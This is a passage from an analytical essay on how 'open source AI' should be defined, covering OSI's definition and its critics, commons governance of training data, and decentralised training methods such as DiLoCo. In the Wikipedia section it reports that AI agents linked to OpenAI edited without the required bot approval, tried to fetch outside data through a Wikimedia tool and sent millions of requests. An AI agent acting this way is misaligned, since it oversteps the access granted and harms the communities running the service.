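The dispute is over the last row. Someone who wants to remove a set of private emails from Pythia has to retrain it without them. A description of the Pile would help that person gather similar text, but training on that text would produce a new model rather than Pythia without the emails. OSI accepted a description because the Pile faces a legal challenge in the United States, and OSI wanted a definition that Pythia would still meet if nobody could lawfully share the data.

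A contributor to the forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* wrote that if every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, they could rebuild it from the source code at once. No outsider could do the same for Llama if every copy of its weights vanished. With Pythia, an outsider who had the Pile, the code and enough computing power could come close.

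The comparison assumes that weights are like a compiled program. A participant in another thread, *Training data access*, denied this, arguing that anyone with the weights and the running code knows exactly which calculations the model will perform, and that publishing the data would not change them. That is correct, but knowing the calculations does little to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is what people mostly want to study.

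A better argument for accepting weights alone is that developers usually change a model by fine-tuning it. But they also keep their data and use it again to train a successor, an option that users with only the weights don't have. The critics therefore have the stronger case about what the old test means. Whether society should insist on the test when the data is private or under copyright is a separate question.

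### The critics in their own terms

Three days after the definition came out, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces copyleft licences, criticised it in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024). His main objection was that the public could not reproduce the scientific process by which developers build these systems. He blamed OSI's decision that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. In his view, this gave influence to companies that stood to profit if OSI retroactively declared their systems open source.

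Kühn also thought OSI had moved far too fast. Programmers had discussed and used free software for many years before anyone wrote the Open Source Definition, whereas OSI had only a handful of recent language models to study. He complained that it had not involved the painters, novelists and musicians whose work fills the training sets. He doubted that haste would achieve anything, because OSI had never secured a trademark on "open source" and so could not stop Mark Zuckerberg from using the phrase.

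His position on data is less absolute than his criticism suggests. He regards freely licensed, public training sets as the ideal, but says he does not yet know whether they are the only way to respect users' rights, and expects the answer to take at least a decade. He asked OSI to relabel the document as recommendations, and announced that he would run for its board to bring that about. He felt he could no longer tell people, as he had been able to for years, that anything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. He has not softened since, and Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejects an appeal to open source principles by GitHub and other companies partly because their AI systems are not free or open source software.

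Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), thinks that definition can be applied to AI unchanged. He told FOSS Force, a free software news site, that OSI's newer definition for AI had failed by OSI's own standard. OSI had hoped it would reduce openwashing, which means calling a system open while withholding what people expect an open system to include, but a year later OSI still listed openwashing as a problem. Perens added that most AI companies had not accepted OSI as an authority.

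Perens also objected that if an AI system remembers its conversations, each user becomes a contributor to it, so making the whole system open would mean publishing what people had told it in private. This is a real problem for services that learn from their users, but not for someone who downloads fixed weights and keeps the conversations on their own computer.

Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK and once sat on OSI's board, drew a different conclusion in the same article. She would define openness separately for software, data and models because the law treats each differently, and she avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever she can.

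The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit that Stallman founded in 1985, has been working on its own criteria. It prefers the term "machine learning" because it does not think these systems have intelligence. At a conference in Brussels in February 2025, two of its staff presented a draft (Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*). Under the draft, users should receive everything they need to control the computing they do with machine learning. The training data should itself be free, and users should be able to retrain the system from scratch as well as adjust the finished model. In their slides, the speakers urged the FSF to be "aspirational" and not to lower its standards, nearly the opposite of OSI's condition that some existing systems must qualify. They left open whether it can be moral to use an application whose training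 data is unavailable.

The FSF has since been more specific about what users need. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, its licensing manager listed the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code. He did so while condemning licences that forbid harmful uses. The FSF considers such licences unethical as well as nonfree.

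In March 2026 the FSF also tried to apply copyleft to a company's training. It had found that Anthropic's training data included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman. The FSF holds the book's copyright and publishes it under a licence that requires derivative works to stay free. According to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the FSF urged Anthropic and similar developers to give users their models, training settings and source code under a free licence. The legal force of the request depends on whether a model counts as a derivative of each book it was trained on. If it did, one copyleft book among millions could oblige a company to release the whole model under a free licence, and an incompatible licence on another book could forbid that release.

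In the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, one reader welcomed the FSF's stance, observing that for many models most of the work goes into collecting and cleaning the data. Outsiders cannot join in that work if they cannot see the dataset. This connects the demand for data to Benkler's account of peer production, since many people could split up the work of sorting and correcting examples, but they could not split up a training run in the same way.

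### Debian's stricter rule

Debian matters to the dispute because OSI took its original definition from Debian's guidelines, and because the project must decide which files to put on its servers. As a Debian developer explained in the mailing-list thread *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), most distributors of free software apply their rules only to programs and do not mind if a free game comes with proprietary artwork, but Debian applies its rules to everything it distributes.

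Debian's members had argued about AI models for years and written an unofficial policy on them. One participant in that work explained why a model is more than data. If a website uses a model to moderate readers' comments, the model determines what happens to each comment, so whoever wants to control the software must be able to change the model. In 2025 Debian's developers considered a formal proposal that was stricter than OSI's definition. According to Debian's page on the proposal, some models might meet OSI's definition but not the proposal's requirements.

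A large part of the software freedom movement demands training data, but the developers did not all agree. Zacchiroli had endorsed OSI's definition, and he wrote on the mailing list that he considers non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code, a view one can hold while still wanting the data.

### Data that developers cannot lawfully share

OSI's main defence is that a strict rule on data would exclude useful systems for reasons unrelated to their developers' intentions. Patients may consent to a hospital training a diagnostic model on their scans but not to the public downloading them. Copyright differs from country to country, and OSI gives the example of Italy, where the state claims rights over images of Michelangelo's David. European law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not distribute copies. Any very large collection will also contain some copyrighted material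 by accident, and OSI does not think a model should lose its open source status whenever someone finds some.

The law can allow developers to train on data without allowing them to redistribute it. A participant in the forum thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* wrote that Japanese law had since 2009 let people train on material such as Common Crawl, a vast copy of the public web, without a licence. If open source projects had to redistribute whatever they trained on, they would lose the benefit of such exceptions, while closed developers would keep it. Maffulli had argued more broadly in 2023 that money could buy hardware and volunteers had shown they could acquire the knowledge, but data was restricted by copyright, privacy law and contracts. He expected new restrictions to leave the field to large companies and government agencies, which already had plenty of data.

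This defence is strong for medical models, although they also expose a weakness in OSI's wording, since a skilled person who has only a description of confidential scans cannot build an equivalent system without finding a comparable set of patients. The defence is weaker for general language models, because OSI itself reports that the Allen Institute trains its OLMo models entirely on open datasets and that EleutherAI has released a more truly open collection of text, the Common Pile. In both cases, critics can easily reply that a developer with excellent reasons to withhold data may still publish the rest under a name other than open source.

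Several people proposed compromises along these lines. The post that opened the *Proprietary Data* thread suggested that OSI require the training data but accept material that anyone can download, even if it isn't licensed for sharing. Under this plan, models with fully open data could go into the main part of Debian, and the others into its side archives for software that falls short of the rules. The author pointed out that Debian had resisted proprietary firmware, the small programs inside hardware devices, for some twenty years before allowing it in the installer in 2022. One reply supported the change to the definition but objected that Debian could not host such datasets even in its side archives, because public availability does not include a right to redistribute.

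The analyst firm RedMonk describes another proposal, which used different names for different degrees of openness. "Open Source AI with Open Data" would have everything under an open licence. "Open Source AI" would include the full training code but perhaps not the data. Below these would come "Open Weights AI", followed by "Weights Available AI" for models whose licences restrict use.

OSI rejected gradations of this kind. It regards open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not, so Linux and BSD both qualify despite their different licences. A contributor to the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* defended this approach, arguing that admitting degrees of openness helps openwashers, who can then claim to be partly open. But the four names would have given readers more information than a single label does, and would still have kept Llama out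 of the upper two tiers. They would not have satisfied critics who insist on published training data, since the second tier lets a developer say "open source" without releasing the data.

### How companies use the word "open"

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study openwashing, built a public comparison of AI models that scores each feature of openness separately. The features, which the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* lists, fall into three groups. The first covers what a developer makes available, including the code, the licence, and the data and weights from both the main training and the later training on feedback. The second covers documentation, such as a scientific paper or a datasheet describing the data. The third covers means of access, such as a software package. A company that releases weights with a short announcement scores well on a few of these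 features and badly on most of the rest. The comparison grew to more than 50 models from over 25 providers and became the European Open Source AI Index, which also offers guides for people choosing a model.

Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, looked at ordinary developers as well as famous companies, collecting the records of about 20,000 Hugging Face models that turned up in searches for "open" or "open source". Nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence, so users have no clear legal permission to do anything with them. About 23% used Apache 2.0. Toscano warns that his searches also caught models that did not belong, and a missing licence is more likely to come from carelessness than from deceit, so his sample is better evidence of confusion about the word "open" than of openwashing.

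Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) audited sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that OSI's definition asks for. The recipe only has to describe the training data, which is a weaker requirement than releasing it. The chart's caption makes the standard slightly unclear, because it lists the ten criteria of the older definition for software, which do not mention training data. Mozilla says it uses "open" throughout the report to mean downloadable weights.

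Some systems outside the sixteen do come with their training data. Mozilla's report opens with a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, names OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that come with their data and recipes. These releases show that developers can meet a demanding standard. They also weaken Kühn's premise and OSI's, because a definition that required data would now cover some systems, though few of the most widely used ones.

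OSI now talks about weights more as its critics do. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that when a developer withholds code and data, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few companies make those decisions for many people.

### Control over one's own computing

The critics care about data because they fear that people will lose control of the computing they depend on. Stallman states this fear most plainly in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, which Hall conducted by email in August 2026. He refused to discuss whether AI models are "open", since he has never advocated open source, and he called large language models "bullshit generators" that do not understand the text they produce. His main complaint, which would stand even if they did understand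 it, is that most people use these models on a company's servers, where the company has total control and users cannot alter the program.

Stallman calls this arrangement "service as a software substitute" and rejects it even when the program on the server is free software, because users cannot change the copy that does their work. On this view a hosted open-weight model is hardly better than a closed one, since people need to run the model themselves and be able to remake it. He does not think this standard is impossible to meet. He said he had heard since January of one language model that seemed to come with all the freedoms, "including the training inputs", and that he would describe it as free if that proved true.

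The FSF's recent examples are more everyday. Kooyman (2026), in *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, describes Google's announcement that schools that refuse its AI for their students will also lose access to Google Search. She blames the schools' long habit of replacing their own systems with a supplier's, which left them exposed to the supplier's later decisions. Such a school would need software it could run without Google. Open weights would provide a good part of that, while the training data of Google's models would not help much.

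The same concern led the FSF into an argument about safety. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel of experts to propose stronger AI laws within two months and to consider an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for the most advanced models. The order does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, replied nine days later. According to Hall's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026), he objected that the order left open who would hold the switch, but he did not oppose the switch itself. He called control over the technology people use "a fundamental part of software freedom". He did not want the companies that supply the models to have such power over other people's computing, and he did not trust even a well-meaning independent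 body to verify the switch.

The FSF objects to remote control of software, not to AI safety work as such. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) had announced that the FSF would serve on an AI safety consortium. Hall takes Farough to mean that only the person using the software should be able to shut it off. Farough did not quite say that, but he did ask the state to put the individual user first.

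If Hall is right, the disagreement with supporters of a kill switch is hard to resolve. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. When people run a model on their own machines, a remote switch works only if they cannot remove it, but freedom 1, the freedom to change a program, includes the freedom to remove the switch. A switch that belongs to the user would help a user whose own AI system misbehaves, but it would not protect other people from a user who means harm.

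## The commons movement's case for governed sharing

Free software activists and open source advocates disagree about training data, but both refuse to let developers restrict what people do with a program. Many people in the commons movement think AI has made that refusal hard to defend. For decades they put photographs, articles and recordings online for others to reuse, and AI companies have since turned this material into products that the contributors neither own nor control. They want the people who produce and look after a shared resource to set rules for its use. They do not want to close off the material entirely, because that would also keep out researchers and archives.

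### The paradox of open

Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski had spent almost twenty years in the open movement when they launched Open Future, a European think tank. In *The Paradox of Open* (2021), they argued that openness can both challenge and strengthen concentrated power. Anyone may use an open resource, but an organisation with more computers, engineers and customers can do more with it. When a few companies dominate the internet, freely shared material tends to increase their lead.

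According to Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), AI training sets had taken in 100 million openly licensed photographs, a quarter of all such photographs, and developers had used millions of pictures of people's faces to build facial recognition systems. The photographers had allowed copying, but that did not mean the people in the pictures had agreed to it. Other open advocates told Keller and Tarkowski that the harm was real but had nothing to do with copyright, so open licences were the wrong tool for addressing it. They accepted this but still thought that those who run open licences and platforms had to respond. They proposed keeping some material open to all, such as public data that is not about people, and adding community rules where simple openness fails.

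The legal scholar James Boyle, in *Misunderestimating openness*, objected that critics of openness had made the wrong comparison. He agreed that powerful companies gain from open resources, but argued that critics need to show these companies would gain less if everything were proprietary, which he doubted. He expected open datasets to matter a great deal to newcomers in AI, who would otherwise face rivals with large private collections. He would rather use competition law to deal with monopolies and privacy law to deal with surveillance than expect the open movement to address both.

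Boyle makes the right comparison, but he leaves out Keller and Tarkowski's preferred arrangement, in which most people use a resource freely and the heaviest users accept conditions. Keller and Tarkowski also still support openness. In Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Keller and Zuzanna Warso wrote that openness alone would not democratise AI, but that any alternative to the large companies had to be open. They also wanted governments to pay for computing power and communities to govern collections of training data.

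### Wikipedia and the crawlers

Copying a Wikipedia article, like copying Linux, does not use it up, but someone has to write the article and pay to send out the copies. AI companies have put pressure on both the writing and the funding.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain why bulk downloading is expensive for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, so it can serve most human readers cheaply from a nearby copy. Crawlers, the programs that companies use to download websites in bulk, also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, which the foundation has to send from its central data centres. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. The bandwidth that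 people and bots used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots collecting material for AI. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many readers played a long video of one of his debates, and some of the foundation's connections, which would normally have had enough spare capacity, filled up for about an hour.

The threat to the supply of articles is less direct. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, describe a cycle in which search engines sent readers to Wikipedia, some of whom became editors or donors. Chatbots and search summaries now give people the information without a visit to the site. Between 2022 and 2025, search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% to 36%. Human page views fell 8% over a year, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames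 AI search and social media* (2025). Tarkowski and Valdelli fear that Wikipedia will become a "dark commons" that AI systems everywhere rely on but nobody sees. They concede that no one has precisely measured what Wikipedia gained from the old cycle, so the loss of editors and donors is still largely a forecast.

In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began to limit automated requests. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), about a third of the requests to its programming interfaces came from senders who did not identify themselves, and these senders now face the lowest limits. Bots that a Wikimedia community has approved are exempt. Commercial users who need more can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

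People who want Wikipedia to stay a commons have criticised this policy on two grounds. A writer for the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its image library for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to crawl it. The same writer defended the "right to fork", which lets anyone copy an entire project and run it elsewhere. Volunteers can use this right against the foundation, and the writer credits an early Spanish fork with helping to keep advertisements off Wikipedia. Birgit Mueller replied that companies also crawl material they could download in bulk, because they use the same tools on every website. Better downloads would therefore not stop the crawlers, but limits on copying could still weaken the volunteers' main safeguard.

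Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, worry more about the payments. They think it fair to charge AI companies, but say the deals come close to enclosure, the fencing of common land for private gain, when the Wikimedia Foundation negotiates them without real community oversight. They would cap the share of its budget that can come from any one company. Without a cap, the foundation might come to depend on the companies it is trying to restrain. They would also spend some of the money on smaller language editions.

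The limits also depend on users identifying themselves. In October 2026 the foundation reported that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had made edits without the approval that its communities require for bots. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some agents tried and failed to use the foundation's note-taking tool to fetch data from other sites. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the same agents sent millions of automated requests and may have contributed to a partial failure of one service in May. Wikipedia found out about the agents' activity months later, despite having detailed rules and thousands of volunteers to apply them.

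### From requests to conditions

Creative Commons first tried to solve the problem with voluntary requests, relying on developers' goodwill to honor them. In June 2025 it launched CC signals, which its *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) presented as a way to get AI companies to give something back. The holder of a collection would attach a standard, machine-readable statement of what it wanted from developers in return for using the material. A holder could ask for credit. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft also let holders ask for money or in-kind help, for themselves or the wider community, or ask that only open source models use the work.

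Critics doubted that the signals would reach developers. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Creative Commons launches CC Signals*, a contributor noted that a typical image file found online doesn't even include a copyright notice. The larger problem was that developers could ignore the signals they did read. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that people consulted about the plan repeatedly raised this point, and that the organisation came to agree.

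A Creative Commons licence sets conditions only on acts that copyright law restricts, and in many countries an exception allows AI training whatever the licence requires. Creative Commons decided against rewriting the licences, because people rely on their terms being the same everywhere. It also found its supporters divided, perhaps irreparably. Some think any attempt to control AI beyond copyright betrays the open movement, and others think it is essential.

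Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) therefore takes a much firmer position. Creative Commons now says that credit must be a requirement, at least where a system retrieves particular documents to answer a question, so that its sources can be identified. It is also designing legally enforceable terms of access for libraries, archives and similar institutions. These terms could set conditions for companies that download a collection in bulk, but would exempt research, preservation and other uses in the public interest. Creative Commons argues that institutions otherwise have only crude choices, and that many are already becoming more restrictive. One of its examples is the ACM, a large computing society, which now recommends a licence for its papers that forbids commercial use and adaptation.

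Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, answered that the plan was about "locking down content" and that supporters of open access should be building free language models instead. Tori Noble argued more broadly on Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists, archives and price-comparison sites all depend on automated access to public pages. Creative Commons tries to meet her concern with its exemption for the public interest, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. Developers could also bypass an institution's terms, which cover only access to its own servers. If the works carry ordinary Creative Commons licences, anyone who has copied them may pass them on to a developer, who would be bound only by the licence.

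### Who decides, and who enforces

Three projects show how differently people can put the idea of governed sharing into practice.

BigScience was a research workshop that Hugging Face coordinated from 2021 to 2022, with over a thousand participants. Working groups chose the languages and the sources of text, and the French state provided time on a public supercomputer. The workshop produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download the weights under a responsible-use licence, the first of the RAIL family. The licence forbids about a dozen uses, among them impersonating people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on these restrictions. This technique comes from copyleft, which the GNU Project had used to preserve freedoms rather than restrictions.

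Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi, or tribes. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in Māori, and in ten days about 2,500 of them recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software but did not publish them, because it feared that outside companies would sell the language back to its speakers. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, Te Hiku acts as the guardian of the data and does not claim to own it. It gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and return any benefits to Māori.

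Switzerland's Apertus model is an example of public AI, which *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) defines as infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible, sustainable and governed in the public interest. The paper argues that open weights are of little use without computing power, further training and someone to run the service, and that public bodies should provide these. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, all under permissive terms. Most of their rules concern the training data. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the owners opted out after the pages were collected, and removed personal information.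 They also ask users to download an updated filter every six months to remove from the model's answers any personal data that people have since asked them to delete.

Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons give a way to compare the three.

| Ostrom's condition | BLOOM | Te Hiku's recordings | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Anyone who accepts the licence | Only those whom Te Hiku approves | Anyone |
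| A say in the rules for users | Workshop members had one; later users do not | Māori have one through their own broadcaster | Only indirectly, as Swiss citizens |
| Rules that suit local conditions | One list for the whole world | Māori custom | Swiss and European law |
| Monitors who answer to users | None | Te Hiku's staff | None for use, though anyone can check the training code |
| Penalties that rise with repetition | None | Te Hiku can limit or end access | None |
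| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None beyond the courts | Direct talks with Te Hiku | Requests to the developers |
| Room for self-government | France paid and let the researchers decide | The law allows the licence but does little to extend its reach | Public institutions make the rules themselves |

Te Hiku is by far the closest to Ostrom's commons. It is a known community that keeps its resource on its own servers, so it can refuse requests and notice breaches, much as Ostrom's successful groups could. In Open Future's *Creative communities*, Jeni Tennison similarly ties the success of open projects to trust and shared purpose among the people in them. The licence covers only Te Hiku's own data, though. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech recognition system in 2022, it listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data, several times what Te Hiku had collected. Te Hiku's staff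 objected strongly, but the licence gave them no say over recordings that OpenAI had obtained elsewhere.

BLOOM was created in an unusually democratic way but had almost no governance afterwards, because BigScience was a temporary project. Apertus is more like a public library, which a state pays for and anyone may use, than a fishery. This model can be excellent, but it puts officials and professors in charge, and Ostrom's research offers little evidence about whether it will last. Apertus will survive only if Swiss institutions keep paying for new versions.

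### Training only on open material

Another way to respect contributors is to use only works that their owners have released. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. All of it was in the public domain or under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share it, and the team excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use. The French company Pleias had assembled a similar collection, Common Corpus, of about two trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

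To test the Common Pile, the team trained two Comma models with 7 billion parameters each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing but on much unlicensed text. The Comma models did well on coding and academic knowledge and worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people put an open licence on casual writing. The results refute the claim that nobody can train a useful language model without unlicensed text. They don't show whether the same approach could produce a leading model, since the Llama models date from 2023 and developers have since trained small models on more than ten times as much text.

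An open licence also leaves some questions about AI training unsettled. Many works in the Common Pile have licences that require credit, which language models do not normally give when they answer questions. Most of the authors chose a licence before chatbots were widely known, much as photographers openly licensed pictures that were later used in facial recognition systems. The largest companies can also download the collection as freely as students can. Judged by Ostrom's standards, the Common Pile lacks rules about who may use it, although it has clear rules about what it includes.

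### The open source objection

Advocates of open source gladly accept public funding and open datasets, but they reject licences like BLOOM's, which breaks the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting fields of endeavour. That rule lets a programmer combine hundreds of open source components without asking what each author thinks of the finished product. If every component had its own list of forbidden uses, somebody would have to read all the lists and check whether they conflicted. The wording of a ban can also block legitimate uses. A swindler would ignore BLOOM's ban on medical advice, but it might stop a cautious clinic from testing the model under a doctor's supervision.

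The restrictions are also hard to enforce. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they do with it. Even a developer who learned of a breach might struggle in court, because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, the developer has to rely on a contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it, not someone who got a copy from a friend.

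Supporters of responsible-use licences reply that copyleft was once an untested condition too. It worked mostly because companies with lawyers preferred to comply, and the same companies read AI licences. A licence also gives a hosting site grounds to remove a modified model that breaks the terms. Legislators are slow, so a developer who knows a model is unfit to judge asylum claims has good reason to forbid that use before any law does.

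Responsible-use licences are only partly comparable to copyleft, because a company that violates the GPL has to distribute a product, which outsiders can examine, whereas someone can misuse a model in private. The licences can influence established companies that sell to the public, but they offer very little protection against people who hide what they are doing. Te Hiku and Creative Commons avoid much of this difficulty by setting their terms before they grant access, when they can still refuse it.

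The disagreement also exists within the movements. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes a workshop where people from universities, government, companies and nonprofits could not agree on whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, or whether it was a goal in itself or a means to something else. Staff from the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla helped write the paper.

### Limits for different reasons

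The commons movement and the AI safety community both think that people who build or hold something valuable should sometimes attach conditions before sharing it, or decline to share it. The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI through misuse or loss of human control. The commons movement worries instead about companies that profit from other people's work and return nothing, and about communities that lose authority over their own language and records. These harms do not require an especially capable model. A speech recogniser that endangers no one's life can still cause the harm Te Hiku fears.

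The two groups therefore want to limit different things. Commons advocates mostly want limits on training data, and they aim these at the largest companies while trying to spare students, archives and small developers. Safety researchers are more concerned with model weights. They may worry as much about an unknown individual as about a large company, since one person with a capable enough model might cause a disaster.

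Sustaining a commons and preventing a catastrophe also require different levels of compliance. The long-lasting groups Ostrom studied could begin with light penalties because a fishery survives a few cheats, and Wikipedia can likewise tolerate some crawlers that ignore its rules if most follow them. A rule that nearly everyone obeys may be enough to sustain a commons, but it would not reassure someone who fears that a single breach could kill thousands of people.

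Public AI could make the disagreement explicit. Its advocates want governments to fund much more capable successors to Apertus and publish the weights. Many safety researchers would first want to know whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which does not depend on who owns the model.

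## The case for decentralised training and ownership

Public bodies can pay for training outside the large companies, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Supporters of decentralised AI would rather not depend on governments either. They want people around the world to pool the computers they already have, train models together over the internet and, in some versions, own them jointly.

Advocates of decentralised training start from a weakness in the case for open weights: people who download a model still cannot train its successor and must wait for whatever its developer publishes next. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) attribute this to engineering. Ordinary training needs thousands of identical chips connected by very fast cables, which only a few organisations can assemble, while the graphics processors (GPUs) in homes, universities and small firms contribute nothing.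 The researchers work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants to put those GPUs to use.

### Volunteers and coins

Decentralised training owes something to peer production, but volunteer computing is a closer model. Gensyn, a company in the field, takes inspiration from SETI@home, whose volunteers lent their home computers to search radio recordings for signs of other civilisations, and from Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Each computer in these projects could finish its share of the work without waiting for the others, but ordinary training is harder to divide this way.

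People from the open source side of AI worked on decentralised training early. In 2021 Michael Diskin, Alexey Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, published a paper on training models in open collaborations. Google DeepMind researchers cited it in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), so the work was known inside one of the largest laboratories.

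Volunteers also lose interest, as EleutherAI found, and cryptocurrency offered a way to pay strangers. Bitcoin's participants earn new coins for the computing they do to maintain a blockchain, a shared record of payments that doesn't rely on a bank. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, values their equipment at about $30 billion. Several AI projects have copied this arrangement, issuing their own coins to people who help train a model.

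### Defensive acceleration

The best-known political argument for decentralising technology comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. In November 2023 he published the essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that most technology makes people better off and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different and needed unusual care.

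Buterin's argument depends on whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Where defence is easy, people can protect themselves and have less reason to hand power to a strong protector. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves. He therefore wants society to speed up the development of defensive technologies, such as protection against epidemics and more secure software, ahead of dangerous ones. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or "differential". He summarised the idea in similar terms a year later in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

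Buterin also criticised both sides of the AI debate for plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. His position appealed to people who usually disagree. *Defensive Accelerationism*, from the P2P Foundation, which promotes peer production and the commons, presents decentralisation as a defence because it keeps any one body from becoming powerful enough to threaten the rest. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the AI safety community, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for people who wanted to start companies based on his ideas.

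Defensive acceleration gives only partial support to decentralised training. A network that trains powerful models might help attackers as much as defenders, and Buterin's test would then count against it. He also doubted that many developers of powerful AI would hold one another in check, as Musk and Zuckerberg hoped. His experience of trying to keep Ethereum decentralised made him fear that such a balance would be unstable.

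### What the projects say they want

The American company Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its mission is "to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Its network, Psyche, runs on the Solana blockchain. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company says that Psyche should use idle chips in data centres, and that the number of idle chips grows as the largest cloud companies buy newer ones.

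Prime Intellect presented its first large run, in 2024, as a step towards open source artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The company has since become more conventional. It trained its INTELLECT-3 model in a centralised setting, and it now sells computing power and hosted training. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's engineers used more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite its coding tool. The agents ran on Prime Intellect's hosting service and used GLM-5.3, a model from a Chinese developer. The company may still want decentralised training but have found that customers would rather pay for something else.

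Bittensor is a blockchain on which separate projects, called subnets, pay people in a coin called TAO for various kinds of AI work. Its appeal is the promise that nobody controls it. Covenant AI, which owned one of the subnets, trained the largest model yet produced this way.

### How distant machines train one model

In ordinary training, each chip works through a small batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that they do this several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that it would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, over typical home connections if the machines shared their full results after every batch.

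In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google DeepMind showed that machines can share much less often. A "machine" here can be one computer or a whole room of them. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights and its own portion of the text.
2. Each machine trains alone for H steps, typically 500.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends off the difference.
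4. The machines average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and every machine starts the next round from the result.

The last two steps amount to a short calculation:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

new θ = θ − αΔ

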